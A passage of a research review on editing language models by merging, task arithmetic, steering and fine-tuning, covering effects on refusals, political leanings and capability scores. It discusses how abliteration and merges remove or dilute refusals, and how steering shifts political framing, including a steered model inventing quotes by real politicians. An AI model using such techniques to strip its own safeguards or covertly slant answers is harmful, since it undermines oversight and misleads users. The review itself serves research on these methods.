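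Post-training made calibration much worse in every model tested. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with no matching rise in accuracy. The table shows how merging affected the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. ToxiGen tests how a model handles toxic language, and a higher score means the model is safer.

| λ | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Hard MATH problems | ToxiGen |
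|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.40 | 67.1% | 52.9% | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that merged models can be more accurate than both parent models while recovering much of the lost calibration, and they suggest λ = 0.5 as a default. On MMLU-Pro, the λ = 0.5 merge scored 4.3 points above the instruction-tuned model and had half the calibration error. But it lost 29.6 points on IFEval and 12.8 on the mathematics problems, so it would make a poor assistant.

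At λ = 0.9 the ability results were much better, with a gain of 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro and a loss of less than a point on each of the other two tests, but the model's ToxiGen score fell by 28.2 points. Undoing a tenth of the weight change removed about two-thirds of the safety gain from post-training, which is the reverse of early saturation. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern, and its ToxiGen score fell from 82.8 to 58.1. ToxiGen doesn't count refusals, so refusals may fade more slowly, but an editor can't assume that they will survive a merge that barely changes ability scores.

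Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk because a merged model is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. Their figures only roughly support this, since all nine Qwen merges scored slightly below the pretrained model on ToxiGen. The argument is also of little use to a developer who wants to deploy the merged model.

Extrapolating further past the edited model, by raising λ from 1.1 to 2, cut the Gemma model's IFEval score from 75.4% to 10.3% and its score on the hard mathematics problems from 55.1% to 0.6%. An editor therefore can't count on extrapolation to strengthen a weak edit.

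### Merging many public versions

Editors often merge several models made by different people. Hitit and colleagues tested this with four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each, they collected 12 public fine-tuned versions, merged random subsets with six methods, and ran 16 benchmarks.

The fine-tuned versions scored 1.1 points below their original models on average, and only a quarter of them beat the original. When the researchers merged all 12 versions using plain task arithmetic, the result beat the original in every case, by an average of 1.0 point. More elaborate methods did worse. TIES, which keeps only the largest weight changes and discards those whose sign conflicts with the majority, gained 0.1 points. One method that rescales the combined change so that all its directions count equally lost 5.4 points.

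The merged models stayed very close to the originals, so the gain doesn't mean that they combined 12 sets of new skills. The software averaged the weight differences, which were nearly at right angles to each other, so most of each one was diluted or cancelled. When the researchers summed the differences instead of averaging them, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

Every pool contained at least one abliterated model, but none of the 16 benchmarks measured refusals. If one of 12 averaged versions has had its refusal direction fully removed, the merge removes only a twelfth of the component along that direction, which may have little effect on refusals. Averaging that version with just one other would remove half, and the benchmarks would probably not show the change.

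### Adding and restoring refusals

In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used task arithmetic to add refusals. They trained two copies of a model on the same harmful requests, one to refuse and the other to comply, and subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's. Changes common to both copies, such as those from learning the topic, should largely cancel. They then added a multiple of the difference to the original model's weights. To limit side effects, they trained only the MLP output channels they had estimated to matter most for refusal, which made up less than 5% of the parameters.

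The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a separate edit for each category of request.

| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 1% | 63.1% | 84.4% | 73.9% |
| Crime | 42.2% → 83.6% | 2.6% | 64.1% | 83.2% | 73.0% |
| Hate | 61.8% → 83.6% | 1.0% | 63.2% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| Health advice | 12.2% → 51.4% | 10.8% | 62.3% | 83.6% | 68.9% |
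| Legal advice | 4.4% → 42.6% | 6.2% | 63.5% | 84.0% | 68.9% |
| Sexual content | 8.4% → 63.8% | 7.2% | 62.3% | 83.8% | 65.4% |

Knowledge and mathematics scores hardly changed. IFEval scores fell by 5.0 to 8.5 points after the three edits that also caused the most false refusals, so the models may have been refusing some of the test's instructions.

To test whether choosing the channels helped, Kasliwal and colleagues made the same edit with all the MLP output channels. Across the five categories in Llama, both versions refused an average of 65.0% of harmful requests, but the restricted edit refused 5.6% of harmless requests and the unrestricted one 8.3%. Nearly all of that difference came from the crime category, where the rates were 2.6% and 15.4%. For sexual content, the restricted edit caused more false refusals. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, it refused slightly more harmful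 and harmless requests. Each edit was trained only once, so this is modest evidence that choosing weights more carefully reduces false refusals.

Other methods restore refusals that a model lost during later training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes taking the refusal direction from the original model and writing it into the weights of the fine-tuned one, which is roughly the reverse of directional ablation.

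A merge can score well on safety just by refusing more. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that standard merging methods did not resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *SLIM* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing merging weights, therefore also reports a balanced score,

(R_h + 100 − R_b)/2,

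where R_h and R_b are the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused. A model that refuses everything scores 50, as does one that refuses nothing. The paper also checks what its safety gains cost. On Llama, its method ranked first of 11 across five domains but third when safety was left out, because it had given up multilingual quality for safety.

### Interference and inherited behaviour

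Two edits that work separately can fail when merged. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to label medical requests with one of four levels of harm, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the copies with equal weights.

| Model | Correct harm labels | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
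|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Labelling copy | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusing copy | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

At half strength, refusal remained almost intact, as in the early-saturation example, but labelling performance fell sharply. The two weight changes were almost exactly at right angles, so they weren't pushing the same weights in opposite directions. But the change from refusal training was four to five times larger in every layer. A harmful medical request probably activates both changes, and since the model can't both label a request and refuse it, the larger change determines the response.

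Size may not be the whole explanation. When Choudhary and colleagues trained both copies on 9,000 examples, which reduced the gap, the plain average still got only 10.5% of labels right and refused only 58.8% of jailbreaks. They tried no other merging weights. But Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics models with three medical ones and lost almost no performance in either subject. Edits may interfere less when they apply to different inputs.

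Merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can also make the result unsafe, as Hammoud and colleagues found in a 2024 study cited by Choudhary and colleagues. One remedy, used in *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), is to estimate from an abliterated model which weight directions weaken refusal, then remove those directions from the other models' weight changes before merging. The paper also notes that researchers tested most earlier safety-aware merging methods only on fixed sets of prompts and a narrow range of models or skills, so the merged models may not stay safe against an attacker who adapts.

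### Choosing λ on the reported tests

Merging makes it easy to try many values of λ and report the best. If nine merges were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard error of 1 point, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high. Merges with similar λ give mostly the same answers, so the real bias is smaller, but it still matters when gains are small.

Hu and colleagues picked their best λ using the same benchmark scores they reported. For Llama 3.1 8B, their best merge scored 33.0% on GPQA, 1.5 points above the better parent, and choosing λ this way could explain much of that lead. It can't explain the gain of more than 4 points for the larger Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, because that benchmark has about 12,000 questions and scores rose and fell smoothly with λ.

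Hitit and colleagues also chose their settings using the same benchmarks they reported. This hardly mattered for task arithmetic, because accuracy was flat for λ between 0.1 and 1.9. TIES was much more sensitive to its settings, so tuning could help it more, but it still performed worse than task arithmetic.

An edit tuned to stay within a limit on false refusals can also exceed that limit in testing. Kasliwal and colleagues chose the strength of each edit to keep refusals of harmless requests below 10%, or 15% for health and legal advice. In their reported results, a few of the 30 edits exceeded the limit, by up to 2.8 percentage points.

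## Editing political leanings and other values

Most of the evidence so far concerns refusals, and it may not carry over to values. Refusals are easy to recognize, so an editor can easily collect requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. A political leaning is harder to recognize because it runs through many topics and shows in which facts an answer includes, which side gets the caveats and how much proof each side has to offer. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) lists 38 ways in which an answer can favour one side while appearing objective. Many of them are hard to spot in a single answer. In one example, the bias is clear only when a reader compares two responses: GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request, but declined to write the same critique of Islam and offered a narrower one.

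The usual way of finding a direction, a difference of means, let Arditi and colleagues switch refusal off, but it also seems to work less well for political leanings. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, subtracting the Democratic average from the Republican one. The resulting direction ranked a Republican tweet above a Democratic one 71.5% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A direction found by training a classifier did so 94.5% of the time. This comparison tested how well the directions separate texts, which is a different task from steering a model.

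Clean contrasting examples are also harder to write. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) built a direction by asking a model to judge questionnaire statements first as a political independent and then as a typical Democrat. Because the direction might have captured the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, the researchers added 90 prompts based on political topics instead of statements.

### Measures that disagree

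The Political Compass Test uses a respondent's level of agreement with 62 propositions to give two scores, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a Mistral model always agreed with one proposition when it had to pick an option but always disagreed with it when it could write freely. Small changes to the prompt also altered the written answers. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* covered 14 languages and found the most libertarian-left answers in English.

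Suppose a model gives a 52% probability to disagreeing with a proposition and 48% to agreeing, and an edit changes these to 48% and 52%. A questionnaire that records only the most likely answer would show a complete reversal. But if the model's written opinions follow the same probabilities, only 4 in 100 would switch from disagreeing to agreeing. An edit that did this on 20 of the 62 propositions could move the model far across the political compass while barely changing its open-ended answers.

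Something similar happened to the GPT-4.1 models that Graham and colleagues fine-tuned. They wrote the right-leaning economics answers in two tones, one academic and the other like a chat assistant's. They also trained one model on balanced answers to the same questions and another on 100 music answers that favoured country songs. The table shows these models' results on three questionnaires. OpinionsQA compares a model's answers with those in a US survey, and the score is the model's closeness to Democrats minus its closeness to Republicans. Wahl-O-Mat is a German tool that matches voters to parties.

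| Model | Political Compass, economic | OpinionsQA | Closest party on Wahl-O-Mat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −8.38 | +0.047 | Greens |
| Right-leaning economics, academic tone | −4.00 | +0.008 | Greens |
| Right-leaning economics, assistant tone | +1.38 | −0.002 | FDP (pro-market) |
| Balanced economics, academic tone | −3.50 | +0.034 | Greens |
| Country music | +3.38 | −0.058 | AfD (furthest right) |

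On all three questionnaires, the assistant-tone economics model ended up further right than the academic one. Yet when a model judge scored open-ended answers on other topics, the assistant-tone model had shifted less than the academic one. The scoring rule may explain part of this. Graham and colleagues scored the Political Compass by the most likely answer, and the two models are 5.4 points apart on it. OpinionsQA scores use the full probabilities, and the models nearly tie. But the Wahl-O-Mat scores also use the full probabilities and still show a wide gap. The academic tone may also have led to more right-leaning written answers, or the judge may have interpreted that tone as right-leaning.

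The balanced model shows why an editor needs a control. On the Political Compass, it moved slightly further right than the academic model trained on right-leaning answers. The same thing happened in open-ended answers when Graham and colleagues repeated the training on a Gemma model. An editor who compared only the right-leaning model with the original would therefore attribute the shift to the right-leaning answers, even though balanced answers also produced it. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning changed models' scores, with no clear difference between political and non-political training data.

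### Steering features linked to social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured how steering changed Claude 3 Sonnet's values and affected its ability. The researchers used dictionary learning to find features, which are directions in the residual stream that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. They picked 29 features related to social bias or political ideology and added each to the activations at strengths from −20 to 20.

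For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, stayed fairly stable at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply at more extreme strengths. This shared range suggests that the damage depended more on steering strength than on the concept. The result is weaker evidence against small losses, because Anthropic estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question and describes the estimates as noisy, and because neither test requires a long written solution.

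The model's values changed considerably within the safe range. Raising the strength of a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Setting a "multiple perspectives" feature to 5 reduced the age bias score on BBQ, a test of nine kinds of social bias, by 17%.

Steering also had large side effects. Amplifying a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Amplifying the anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while amplifying the immigration feature increased them by only 3.9%. Anthropic points out that it labelled the features by the texts that activate them, which doesn't establish what amplifying them does. Preliminary tests of prompting found a comparable balance of intended and unintended effects, so steering had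 no clear advantage in precision.

Refusals were also hard to change with features without losing capability. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that feature steering in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, lowered scores for factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a test question, so excess caution doesn't explain the drop.

A good result on one bias test may not carry over to another. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues tuned steering vectors for eight kinds of bias on the BBQ bias test. Scores improved by an average of 12.8% on BBQ but only 1% on StereoSet, a different test of stereotypes.

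### Retuning with adapters and preference training

Few studies of political editing report capability scores alongside political ones, and those that do usually rely on one or two tests, which weakens any claim that value edits cause little capability loss. *PoliTune* (2024), for instance, used DPO to move Llama and Mistral models left or right, and illustrated the quality of the results with sample answers. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 31,848 passages from right-leaning writing, which moved it rightward on four political tests. These experiments show that fine-tuning can shift a model's political leanings, but they provide much less evidence about how it affects capability.

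The most informative comparison, though small, comes from *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024). Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues had Mistral 7B answer 100 political questions as a Republican, 20 times each, then trained the model on these 2,000 answers using low-rank adapters. To measure its attitude, they told the model only that it was an American, put it in a debate about racism with a simulated Republican and a simulated Democrat, and asked it to rate the seriousness of racism from 0 to 10. For the last row of the table, they trained a model further with DPO, treating the Republican answers as preferred and Democratic ones as rejected.

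| Training | Attitude score | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scores) | 8.4 | 83.6% | 59.0% |
| Imitation, rank 16 | 5.1 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Imitation, rank 64 | 4.3 | −2.4 | −2.7 |
| Imitation, rank 128 | 2.5 | −3.9 | −4.7 |
| Imitation, rank 256 | 1.9 | −9.8 | −10.4 |
| DPO, rank 8 | 0.4 | −2.2 | −2.0 |

With imitation training, a larger shift in attitude always came with a larger loss of ability. DPO shifted the attitude more than any other adapter but lowered the MMLU score only about a fifth as much as the rank-256 adapter did. A weaker effect therefore can't explain DPO's smaller loss, though it could explain the smaller losses in many of the comparisons of refusal edits.

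It is less clear why DPO reduced capability less. Taubenfeld and colleagues didn't test imitation training at rank 8, so the low rank may have helped as much as the method. They also raised the adapters' scaling constant along with the rank, so the larger adapters may have done more damage simply because they made larger changes. The table's measure of attitude is one rating on one topic, although other topics followed a similar pattern. At 0.4 out of 10, the model rates racism as almost no problem, which may be more extreme than someone editing the model would want.

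Graham and colleagues offer the best recent evidence on capability loss. Like the right-leaning economics model, all but one of their GPT-4.1 models kept steady scores on GSM8K, their only ability test. The exception, which was trained on false answers about food safety, lost 16.2 points. But GSM8K doesn't measure knowledge of history or economics, which a political edit seems more likely to harm.

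The clearer side effect was the spread to other topics. Graham and colleagues compared training the model with giving it a prompt that contained five of the training examples. Their judge scored answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On new economics questions, the prompt moved answers rightward by 0.21 and training moved them by 0.26. On unrelated topics, the prompt had almost no effect, while training moved answers rightward by an average of 0.19. A model's economic answers can therefore shift right with little change on other topics. The left-leaning prompt did affect other topics, moving answers by 0.13 to 0.19 on most of them, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for training.

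Training data can shift a model's views on other topics without being openly political. Training on 50 answers to workplace questions, written like a human resources consultant's advice and focused on systemic causes, moved the model left on other topics 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. Mixing in an equal number of neutral examples halved the spread to other topics when the economics data leaned left and removed most of it when the data leaned right. GPT-4.1 leaned left to begin with, so Graham and colleagues suggest that dilution weakens a shift more when the shift goes against the model's existing lean. The mixing may also have weakened the intended change in economic views, so the edit wasn't necessarily more precise.

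*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* investigates what inside a model causes fine-tuning on one political topic to shift its stance on others. The researchers fine-tuned models on six political topics and compared how strongly each neuron responded before and after. They distinguish general political neurons from neurons specific to one topic. If political training mostly changes the general neurons, an edit meant for one topic would have to avoid them.

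Value training can also make a model worse at representing people who disagree with it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained models towards one group's answers to survey questions until they favoured that group on 89% of religious questions. The models' success rate at adopting another group's view when asked fell from 42% to 32%. Further training on recognizing different groups' views raised it to 78% and left the models' own answers as lopsided as before, so the value edit could be kept without the loss.

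### Steering along a partisan direction

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B along the trained classifier's direction at layer 18 of 32, shifting the activation by 15% to 30% of its length. The 150 prompts were mostly unfinished sentences on contested issues. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage when steered left, and with a description of the policy as a nightmare for taxpayers when steered right.

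The model attributed that phrase and an estimate of the tax increase to a real Republican congressman, and Tam could find no source for either. Other completions invented statements by Barack Obama and several well-known doctors. The model tended to choose speakers whose politics matched the steering, which makes the invented statements more believable. No multiple-choice test would detect this loss of accuracy. It is uncertain how much of the loss steering caused, because the published examples don't include unsteered completions and the model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the direction instead of amplifying it.

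Steering changed the model's answers to some prompts with no explicit politics. Asked for the best places in the US to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. Its answers to questions about cars and home energy were similar either way.

Removing the direction didn't reliably make the model neutral, so ablation works less well here than it does for refusals. The model wrote a plain biography of Bernie Sanders, but its completion about Medicare for All still sounded conservative, and the one about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that several directions may encode partisanship, or that later layers may rebuild it.

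### Changing the framing but not the positions

Phan and colleagues wanted a model to treat the political left and right alike, whatever positions it held. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. For half of the prompts, a judge compared the model's answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic, and gave the highest score to answers midway between them. This score was multiplied by a helpfulness score, so the model couldn't get a high reward by dodging the question. For the other half, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

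They then tested the model on 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Consistency of framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. On a separate test of whether a model helps both sides equally, the score rose from 82% to 98%. But when the model chose between policy proposals, its preferences became only somewhat more centrist and stayed within the original model's range. A questionnaire about policy would therefore have missed most of the change, which is the reverse of the earlier worked example.

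The helpfulness scores cover political requests, so they don't measure the training's effect on mathematics or coding. They do rule out the simplest way to appear balanced, answering everything evasively. Phan and colleagues found that Anthropic's system prompt for even-handedness worked partly in this way on Claude Opus 4.7. Consistency of framing rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

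### Two retrained versions of DeepSeek-R1

Two companies have edited the political behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Before the edits, the model avoided topics that China censors or answered with approved Communist Party messaging, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, so the edits both removed refusals and changed expressed values.

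Perplexity's *R1 1776*, an edited version of DeepSeek-R1, came first. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts listed about 300 censored topics, and the company built a classifier to find prompts about them. It collected 40,000 prompts in several languages, wrote factual answers with reasoning in R1's style, and fine-tuned the model on them. On a test of 1,000 prompts, the original model censored about 85% of its answers and the edited model censored none. Scores on MMLU, MATH-500 and DROP, a reading test, changed by a few tenths of a point. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, but this difference means little because the competition has only 30 problems.

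Perplexity ran these tests itself and concluded that the edit had no impact on core reasoning. Microsoft later compared R1 1776 with its own version of R1, *MAI-DS-R1*, and found that R1 1776 had regressed significantly on grade-school math problems in Chinese. Perplexity's four benchmarks are in English, so they could easily have missed damage confined to another language. Microsoft is a competitor, but its finding shows how much a claim of no capability loss depends on the choice of tests.

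Microsoft's version, released in April 2025, used far more data, with about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where R1 showed bias and 110,000 examples about safety and appropriate refusals. DeepSeek-R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets, which may have helped preserve the way the model reasons. Microsoft reports that general performance is on par with the original, and that the model is less likely to produce harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776. On 3,300 previously blocked prompts in 11 languages, it answered 99.3%, the same share as R1 1776, and its answers were more relevant.

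Microsoft also did its own testing. The two companies' methods differed in the extra data, the safety examples and the source of the answers, so Microsoft's comparison can't show whether any one of these protected the Chinese mathematics score. Both companies mainly measured whether the model would answer and how well it addressed the question. A model can answer every question about Chinese politics and still slant its answers in a new direction, and neither company published a test of framing like Phan and colleagues'.

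## Comparing techniques at equal effect

Researchers who introduce a method usually choose the baselines they compare it with, and that choice can determine the result. For example, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) proposes a projection-based form of steering. On one task, steering Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TruthfulQA, it had a much larger effect than low-rank adapters and reduced the model's capabilities less. But in broader comparisons by other researchers, adapters did better than most kinds of steering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that most studies compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and few include fine-tuning or adapters.

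### Prompting, training and steering on one target

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared all of these on two Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The target was neither a refusal nor a value. It was one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which the model had to work into its answers to ordinary instructions. A model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (C), for addressing the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

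3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall. The table averages the two layers tested in each model.

| Method | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Trained low-rank edit to activations (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
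| Steering vector trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Dictionary-learning feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Steering did worse than prompting and fine-tuning even though it was the only method with a strength to adjust. Wu and colleagues picked the best strength for each concept using half of the instructions, then scored steering on the other half. Someone who deploys an edit may not be able to retune it for each case, so *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests steering methods at one fixed setting.

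These scores don't show which method does the least damage for the same effect, because each method expressed the concept to a different degree. They also count only two kinds of damage, lost relevance and lost fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They tested 23 methods on the same two models, ran the adjustable ones at several strengths, and measured eleven side effects, including changes in MMLU, mathematics, social bias and false refusals. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also causing larger side effects on average. One trained method raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 out of 2, but worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range.

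Some of the methods had nearly the same effect on the 2-billion-parameter model, so we can compare their capability loss directly. The table pairs these methods. All figures are changes on the judge's two-point scale.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Steering vector from preference training | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
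| | | | |
| Low-rank adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Steering computed by an auxiliary network | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| | | | |
| Trained low-rank edit to activations | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

In each pair, one method lost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much relevance as the other, and a difference in effect can't explain that. The last pair is the closest to a comparison of careful and crude editing. The careful edit lost less relevance, although full fine-tuning covered only 13 concepts and the other methods covered 50. But the two steering methods in the table don't change the weights, and both lost more relevance than the prompt or the adapter.

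Results also depend heavily on implementation, so a method's low rank in a table like AxBench's may reflect how it was set up. In AxBench, a directly trained steering vector had an overall score of 0.001 at layer 20 of the smaller model, but Yang and colleagues raised the concept score by 0.71 with the same method at the same layer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, repeated AxBench with a better procedure for choosing and labelling dictionary-learning features, and those features came close to the adapter's score.

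### Steering during training

Researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or hallucination. An editor can subtract one at inference, as in ordinary steering. In preventative steering, the editor instead adds the vector while fine-tuning the model and removes it afterwards. Adding the vector pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't need to move along that direction itself to fit the data. For example, if some training data would raise an activation's component along the vector from 0 to 4, the editor can add the 4 instead. The weights then don't need to change to produce that increase, and the component returns to 0 when the vector is removed.

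In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi compared steering at inference with preventative steering at equal effect. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but made it hallucinate more. They found the strength at which each method brought hallucination back to its original level, a score of about 20 out of 100. At those strengths, steering at inference cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores, while preventative steering left accuracy at 79% and MMLU almost unchanged.

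At the same effect, one way of using a vector reduced new knowledge by 56 points and the other by 14. Some of that loss may be hard to avoid. Chen and Arditi point out that new facts and hallucinations are similar for the model, because both lie outside what it originally learned, so pushing the model away from one is likely to suppress the other. The experiment used one model and 20 questions about hallucination, and MMLU was its only test of general ability.

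Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, independently tested preventative steering on three models and found a side effect not reflected in MMLU scores, which changed by at most 2.1 points within each series of runs. As they strengthened steering against hallucination, the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 72.3% to 4.4% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Hallucination fell much less. The models became safer in this case, probably in part because steering reversed damage that the hallucination data had done to refusals. When they steered against sycophancy, the direction of the change varied by model and test. In Llama, HarmBench success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while unsafe compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%.

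Tang and colleagues couldn't match the effects of the two uses. They applied inference steering to the original models, whose trait scores ranged from 4% to 34%, while fine-tuning produced scores of 89% to 100%. Each result also comes from a single run.

### Side effects across steering methods

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, compared five methods for steering models towards fewer refusals, less hallucination or less bias. It tested them on three models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters and measured what else changed across 18 datasets. If y is the original score on the target behaviour and y' the steered score, the effect is (y' − y)/(1 − y), the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. The side effect is the root mean square of the score changes on everything else.

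Steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2% on average, whichever behaviour it targeted. It changed social behaviours such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgments, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Testing only reasoning would have made these edits look far more precise than they were.

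Siu and colleagues rank the methods by the ratio of effect to side effect rather than comparing them at equal effect. An edit with a 7% effect and a 1% side effect gets the same ratio as one with a 49% effect and a 7% side effect. If side effects grow faster than the effect as strength rises, the ratio favours weak edits. One method had ratios above 7 for bias in two models, although no bias edit achieved more than a fifth of the possible improvement.

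Another of their experiments comes closer to a matched comparison. By default, they rejected any setting that shifted the model's next-token predictions on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, refusal steering was more effective, but side effects often more than doubled. Conditional steering was about as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. It did worse on bias, where its detector triggered on too many ordinary prompts.

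### Does cost depend only on how far the outputs move?

Capability loss may instead depend only on how much an edit changes the probabilities of the model's possible responses, regardless of the technique used. *RealControlBench* (2026) observes that prompting, fine-tuning and steering act on different things but can all be compared through the output distributions they produce.

The main evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and selected those with the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved scores on six benchmarks of old abilities much better than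 supervised fine-tuning did.

The best predictor they found of this forgetting, regardless of method, was the KL divergence KL(P‖Q) from the original model P to the trained model Q, averaged over prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

To test the idea more closely, they used an image network small enough to train to completion many times. They trained it to label each image of a digit with any digit of the same parity, and measured how much it forgot about classifying clothes. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both training methods. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the activations 52% to 55%. They also calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on those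 labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is the most persuasive part of the work, because it changes the distance from the original predictions while keeping the training method the same.

Two edits with the same effect can move a model by different distances. Suppose a model complies with 80% of certain requests, refuses 18% in one wording and refuses 2% in another, and an editor wants it to refuse 80%. If both wordings become four times as common, rising to 72% and 8%, the divergence between the original and edited outputs is 0.83. If the training examples all use the rarer wording, and the model ends up refusing 72% in that wording and 8% in the other, the divergence is 1.18. Any edit that reaches 80% refusal has a divergence of at least 0.83. Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it reinforces answers the model already gives.

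For careful edits, the hypothesis predicts that limiting an edit's rank, direction or layer helps only if the edit then achieves its effect with less divergence. If that is right, the rank-1 adapters of Xue and Mirzasoleiman did little damage because they kept the model's outputs close to the original, not because they spared particular directions in the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't test rank as a rival predictor because all their training methods produced full-rank changes.

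Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, offer some support for the idea that different techniques do much the same thing. They compared steering, using one learned constant vector per layer, with rank-8 adapters on 17 tasks and 18 models. Average accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.746 with the vectors and 0.745 with the adapters. The two also pushed activations in related directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.06 for an adapter with random weights. However, similar accuracy on the trained tasks doesn't establish that the two techniques have the same side effects.

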